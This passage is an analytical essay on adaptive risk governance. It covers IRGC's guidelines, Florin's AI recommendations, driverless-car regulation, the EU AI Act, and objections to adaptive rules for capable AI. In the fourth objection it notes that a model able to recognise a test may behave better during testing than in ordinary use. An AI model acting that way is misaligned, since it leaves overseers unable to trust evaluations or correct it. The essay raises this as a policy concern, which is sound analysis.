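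Critics were harsher. ISDB, MiEF and NCC (2016), three groups that scrutinise medicines and drug policy, called the pilot "clearly a failure" and objected that commercial secrecy kept the public from seeing the details. Medical Xpress' *Adaptive pathways* (2016) reports that IQWiG, Germany's institute for assessing treatments, concluded that neither EMA nor the industry had worked out how to use data from everyday care. The approach relies on such data to make up for thinner evidence at the start. EMA itself listed sound methods for collecting these data among the points that needed more thought.

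Withdrawing a drug is another weak point. Hans-Georg Eichler of EMA told IRGC's conference that if a company fails to deliver the studies it promised, taking the drug off the market can be difficult or impossible. A binding plan gives the regulator a legal claim to the evidence, but patients and doctors may already depend on the drug.

The guidelines also suggest sharing the financial risk, for instance by making a company refund the cost of a treatment that doesn't work. *Managed Entry Agreements for Pharmaceuticals in the Context of Adaptive Pathways* (Bouvy, Sapede and Garner, 2018) found that between 2006 and 2016 European payers did not commonly use agreements tied to results for drugs with conditional approval.

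The pilot shows that regulators, companies and patients can agree on a plan for gathering evidence, at least for a few drugs. Its published figures are counts of applications and meetings, so they don't measure whether patients fared better than they would have under conventional licensing.

### When revision is worth its cost

Morgan, Florin and their colleagues pointed out in 2025 that planned adaptive regulation requires somebody to pay for monitoring, and that unstable policy is itself a burden. They think the approach is most useful when technology, science or social conditions are changing fast enough for regulators to learn something worth acting on. The best interval between reviews varies from case to case, and they advise choosing carefully where to use the approach.

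More frequent reviews keep a rule more up to date but give companies less time to build anything around it. Wiener and colleagues suggest a partial solution: revising a rule only within limits set at the start. For example, a law could fix the level of safety that cars must reach and let regulators update the technical means of reaching it. This works best when people agree on the goal, and less well when the new evidence is about whether the goal was right.

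### Does any of this work?

Evidence that the guidelines improve outcomes is thin because, as Mazri and Florin recognise, the improvement is hard to measure. The best test would be the losses an organisation avoided, but those losses never happened, and benefits may take years to appear. They therefore offer a second test, in which a reviewer judges the process by whether the methods were scientifically sound, staff kept the data and assumptions up to date, and the work was open.

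Judging the process is reasonable when nobody can observe the outcome. It also protects a careful manager from blame for bad luck. But it can't establish that a careful process prevents more harm than a cheaper one, which is what a finance director would want to know. The organisations described in the guidelines don't establish this either. Swiss Re, EFSA and RIVM already had their own systems, and the guidelines drew on them.

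IRGC had the same trouble assessing itself. Morgan and colleagues write that its influence was difficult to measure beyond anecdotes. They report steady citations, and Chinese studies that applied its general framework to subjects from food safety to campus bullying. A former OECD director called IRGC "the scout before the caravan", meaning that it guided the people who later wrote policy. Liu Yanhua, a Chinese vice-minister who sat on IRGC's board, later used its approach to study climate risks as chair of a national expert committee. These examples show that people read and used IRGC's work, but they come from authors who helped run IRGC. Most also concern the general framework or IRGC as a whole, not the 2015 guidelines.

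Even the link with drug licensing is weaker evidence of influence than it may seem. IRGC's advisers worked with EMA on adaptive licensing, but Morgan and colleagues say that IRGC's synthetic biology work borrowed from that project, so at least in this case IRGC took ideas from medicines regulation.

Better evidence would require comparing policies. Wiener and colleagues propose that the EU and the US coordinate experiments, with one trying a new policy while the other serves as the control. A few years of data might show a difference in frequent harms such as road accidents. But both sides could go decades without a rare disaster, in which case the comparison would provide little evidence about which policy was safer.

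## What did Florin and IRGC say about AI, and does the approach fit it?

Florin wrote little about AI under her own name, and other people wrote most of what IRGC published on it. Those publications mainly covered algorithms that make one kind of decision, such as who gets a loan or when a car should brake. IRGC closed in the year after ChatGPT made general-purpose AI widely known.

### What Florin signed

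In November 2020 IRGC and TRIGGER, an EU-funded research project, held an online conference on digital technology. According to EcoCloud, an EPFL research centre, Florin reminded participants that AI is only a means to an end. The remark is too general to show which rules she favoured.

*Nine recommendations for the governance of AI systems* (Florin, 2022) is much more specific. It advised the EU in February 2022, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. Florin agreed with the EU's plan to treat a system as high-risk if it decides critical matters for people without proper human oversight. Even software that schedules hospital appointments can do harm if it fails to recognise an urgent case. She wanted policymakers to focus on particular uses of AI rather than on permitting or banning the technology as a whole, because benefits and risks arise from how it is used. Some uses might still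 need a complete ban, such as weapons in which an algorithm decides whom to kill. She also wrote that regulation must adapt to changes in technology and in society's choices.

Florin's third recommendation was to extend the precautionary principle to some uses of AI, because digital technology can spread faster than researchers can study its effects. Governments had mainly applied the principle to health and the environment. On her reading, it requires measures against harm until there is enough evidence that a technology won't cause severe harm, or that techniques exist to prevent such harm. She thought this could encourage innovation, for example in privacy protection.

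This fits awkwardly with her second recommendation, which says that a risk-based law implies having evidence of harm before restricting a use. The regulator would then have to show that a use is dangerous, whereas the precautionary principle requires someone to show that it is safe. A law could apply one rule to ordinary uses and the other to severe risks, but Florin doesn't say how to separate the two.

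The ideas aren't purely hers, either. A note at the end credits Aengus Collins with a first version. He and Florin also wrote a final report for TRIGGER in 2021. Her signature is good evidence that she endorsed the nine recommendations, but not that she came up with them.

The 2025 history of IRGC, which Florin wrote with Morgan and others, mentions AI only briefly. They write that AI has made genetic engineering more powerful and efficient but has created privacy risks for people whose data it uses. They also write that IRGC sometimes seemed to be slowing innovation. They add in a note that this was particularly true of global AI governance, where some technical experts felt that current regulations were holding innovation back. They don't assess this complaint, though they defend IRGC's habit of looking at neglected risks early.

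### What IRGC published under other names

IRGC's digital work included *Forged Authenticity*, a 2019 policy brief on deepfakes, and the proceedings of a 2020 conference. The conference page, *Governance Of and By Digital Technology* (2020), distinguishes rules for technology from government by technology, in which algorithms could leave people and societies less able to make their own decisions. For example, Bryan Ford, an EPFL computer scientist, told the conference that he accepted AI in a sensor that measures a car's speed, but not in the decision about whether the police should stop the driver.

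The most detailed document is IRGC's *The Governance of Decision-Making Algorithms* (2018), which followed a two-day workshop near Zurich with 30 specialists in AI, regulation, industry and insurance. Kujtesë Bejtullahu Michalopoulos wrote it, with contributions and editing by Florin and Gilles Dubochet. It focuses on algorithms that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In 2018, few organisations other than large technology companies, certain governments and some innovative firms used them.

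Its central advice is to judge an algorithm against whatever it would replace in medicine, aviation or criminal justice, not against perfection, because human decision-makers are also biased and make mistakes. But an algorithm can make fewer mistakes overall and still make worse ones, including some that no competent person would make.

Even a very low error rate can be a problem when a system screens millions of people. The report mentions SKYNET, a system proposed to the US National Security Agency for finding terrorist couriers from phone data. A false-alarm rate of 0.008% across about 55 million people means about 4,400 false alarms (0.00008 × 55,000,000).

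Algorithms that keep learning are harder to test. If a developer trains an algorithm in a laboratory and releases it in versions, someone can test each version before its release, much as a regulator licenses a product. But an algorithm that learns continuously from its users may soon behave differently from how it did when it passed the test. The workshop's participants did not yet know how to test such systems well.

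A model can also learn a pattern that is correct but dangerous if misinterpreted. One model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to survive. Doctors had been treating those patients more aggressively, so a hospital that relied on the model's result without knowing this might have withdrawn the care that was saving them.

Bias is difficult to remove for a related reason. A developer can delete race from the data, but a postal code may still reveal it. To check for this, the developer may need information that privacy law discourages companies from collecting. The report leaves open whether society would accept collecting it and whether the law would have to change.

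The workshop also sorted systems by what people can do about a bad decision. A person "in the loop" makes the decision at some stage, a person "on the loop" watches and can step in, and a person "off the loop" can't take control back. Supervision from "on the loop" often fails in practice. In high-speed trading, for example, an algorithm can place orders worth millions in a fraction of a second, too fast for a supervisor to step in.

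The report's closing paragraph favors adaptive governance over a one-time decision such as a moratorium, and warns that people must remain able to stop the process where damage might be irreversible. None of this was written with today's general-purpose models in mind. An unsigned IRGC web page later listed limits on generative AI and a longer-term view of AI's benefits and risks as possible future work, but IRGC closed before taking them up.

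### Driverless cars: a good fit

IRGC applied its approach to AI most clearly in the report of its January 2016 conference in London. It argued that waiting for driverless cars to be perfect would lead to deaths, because people would go on driving badly in the meantime. Regulators might do best to allow the cars when they are only somewhat safer than human drivers, perhaps with the most dangerous drivers as the first customers. Regulators might even allow the cars slightly earlier, if experience on the road would improve them faster.

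The second, bolder proposal depends on where the improvement comes from. As an invented example, suppose that human drivers injure 100 people a year in a town, and that driverless cars would replace them all. The cars would injure 110 people in their first year and 20 fewer each year after that, down to a minimum of 50.

| Policy | Injuries over five years |
|---|---|
| Keep human drivers | 100 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 500 |
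| Admit the cars now | 110 + 90 + 70 + 50 + 50 = 370 |
| Wait a year, if the cars improve only in public use | 100 + 110 + 90 + 70 + 50 = 420 |
| Wait a year, if the cars improve just as fast in private tests | 100 + 90 + 70 + 50 + 50 = 360 |

Early admission prevents 50 injuries if the cars can learn only on public roads, but causes ten if test tracks and simulations work equally well. The calculation also doesn't account for who gets hurt, and the extra victims in the first year may be pedestrians who never agreed to take part.

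One of them was a woman killed by an Uber test car in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. The 2018 report on algorithms quotes US investigators' preliminary findings that the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. The software determined that emergency braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control and relied on the human operator to act, but the system wasn't designed to alert the operator. The workshop's participants worried that people may reject a technology after its first failure, which would also end the learning that admitting it early is meant to allow.

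Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since reported that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This strongly supports the first version of IRGC's argument, since a regulator who had insisted on perfection would have prevented very few injuries and allowed many more. It gives weaker support for admitting cars that are still more dangerous than human drivers, because we can't tell from a good average over many miles how much of the improvement required early public use.

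Regulators also have to choose how to give permission. Morgan and colleagues quote a conclusion from IRGC's June 2016 workshop in Zurich on driverless cars that exceptions to existing rules might be better than new laws until people had learned enough from real cases and small steps. An exception can cover a single city or type of road, and a regulator can usually withdraw it faster than a legislature can change a law.

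Driverless cars suit adaptive regulation because crashes happen often enough to count, human drivers provide a benchmark, a single crash does limited damage, and a regulator can take the cars off the road the next day. Few of these conditions hold for the most capable AI models.

### The EU AI Act: built to learn, within limits

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes many of the features that planned adaptive regulation needs.

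| Feature | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Companies report serious incidents; national authorities report each year on supervised trials of new systems; the Commission reports each year on police use of live biometric identification |
| Scheduled reviews | The Commission reviews the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year, and most other major parts every four years |
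| Changes without a new law | The Commission can change the list of high-risk uses, and the computing threshold for the strictest rules on general-purpose models, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| Changes that need a new law | Banned practices and the basic structure of the Act |

The last row matters because the Act's structure has already failed once. Schrepel recounts in *Adaptive Regulation* that the Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by purpose, such as education or law enforcement, and gave each purpose a level of risk. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, didn't fit because one model could help with a medical diagnosis, write a poem or produce software. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) lists emerging uses as different as patient triage and songwriting. Parliament responded to ChatGPT by adding a chapter on general-purpose models, with duties that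 depend on what a model can do rather than how people use it.

Schrepel points out that this worked only because the Act hadn't yet passed. If it had become law a year or two earlier, the Commission could have added new uses to the list but would have needed new legislation to regulate the models themselves.

The episode also counts against Florin's advice, given nine months before ChatGPT's release, that regulators should focus on uses instead of the technology. IRGC had said the same in 2018. That is still good advice for a medical device or a car. But some dangers of a model with thousands of uses come from its general capabilities, and regulators who look only at each use will address them late. Florin's advice that rules should adapt has held up better.

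In November 2025, the Commission made its first large proposal to change the adopted Act. Partly because the supporting technical standards were late, it proposed postponing many duties for high-risk systems that were due to start in August 2026. This needed an amending law. Nobody could have collected evidence of the duties' effects, because they hadn't started. The delay may have been sensible, but IRGC's definition of planned adaptive regulation requires more than a response to missing preparations.

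### The most capable models: four objections

The first objection is that adaptive governance may be too slow for AI. The technology upset the Act's original design in a single month, so a four-year review is slow, and even annual reviews may come too late. Regulators can tie some rules to events instead of dates, so that a stricter duty begins when a model reaches a stated capability. Georgetown Law (2025) also recommends letting regulators act sooner and experiment, because their current tools are reactive and make outdated results hard to revisit. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) goes further and recommends that regulators improve their own methods of learning as they go.

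These measures would shorten the delay, but an automatic trigger works only for developments that somebody foresaw. The 2021 drafters could have written good triggers for education and policing and still have missed general-purpose models. So a regulator also needs the power to take temporary action against unexpected dangers until legislators can respond.

The second objection is that developers know far more about their models than regulators do. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (Wansley, 2016) describes a possible result. US agencies must meet a high standard of evidence before they regulate, so they wait for more information about a new technology. Meanwhile the industry consolidates and gains political influence, and by the time an agency can justify a rule, companies are strong enough to block it. Wansley's examples were fracking, e-cigarettes and driverless cars.

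Reporting duties help, and so do the independent audits and stress tests that the 2018 workshop recommended. Georgetown Law also proposes building access points into digital systems so that regulators can examine them. But regulators still need staff who can interpret what they find. Testing AI is also difficult because a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Evidence from tests should therefore count for less than evidence from real use, even though testing is meant to find problems before real use.

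The third and most serious objection is that adaptive governance relies on learning from mistakes, and some mistakes can't be undone. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them and no regulator can get them back. The guidelines already exclude trial and error where people can't contain the damage, and the 2018 report also warns of irreversible harm.

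Rare disasters also provide very little to learn from. Suppose that some use of AI has a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The chance of ten years without one is 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. After ten years without a catastrophe, a regulator could therefore only just rule out a risk that high at the usual 95% standard, though nobody would knowingly accept such a risk. The first clear evidence of a catastrophic risk may be a catastrophe, whereas driverless cars can build up a useful safety record because ordinary crashes are common.

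*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies. For extreme risks, it recommends instead that regulators first specify the extreme outcomes and then explore ways of dealing with them, for instance by using scenarios to imagine an outcome before there is any sign of it. This is similar to Step 2 of the guidelines and is a useful way to find intervention points, but regulators still have to decide what a developer may not do in the meantime.

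Florin's precautionary principle offers a better answer to that question. Regulators could let most uses go ahead and revise the rules as they learn, while requiring evidence of safety before any irreversible step. However, they would sometimes block a harmless model, perhaps for years, because its developer couldn't prove it was harmless. That seems acceptable to guard against a small number of extreme risks, but not for AI in general.

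The fourth objection is that companies may use each review to weaken the rules. The George Washington paper calls attention to such reactions, including evasion of a rule and political backlash against it. It recommends preparing to cope with harm in case prevention fails. Schrepel adds that consulting companies during a review brings in practical knowledge but also gives them a chance to capture the review. He also argues that rules officials can change at will threaten legal certainty.

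Fixed laws have this problem too. Companies can lobby before a law passes, and The Regulatory Review notes that rules tend to stay in place even when evidence suggests changing them, so a weak rule may last a long time. Schrepel wants reviewers to be able to tighten or loosen a rule, because allowing only tightening leads to over-regulation and allowing only loosening invites capture.

For the most dangerous capabilities, though, loosening a rule should be harder than tightening it. A regulator could tighten a rule temporarily on a credible warning, but loosen it only after publishing evidence that the change is safe. Companies would then have a reason to produce that evidence, and a postponement like the one the Commission proposed in 2025 would need a better justification than delays in preparing supporting documents.
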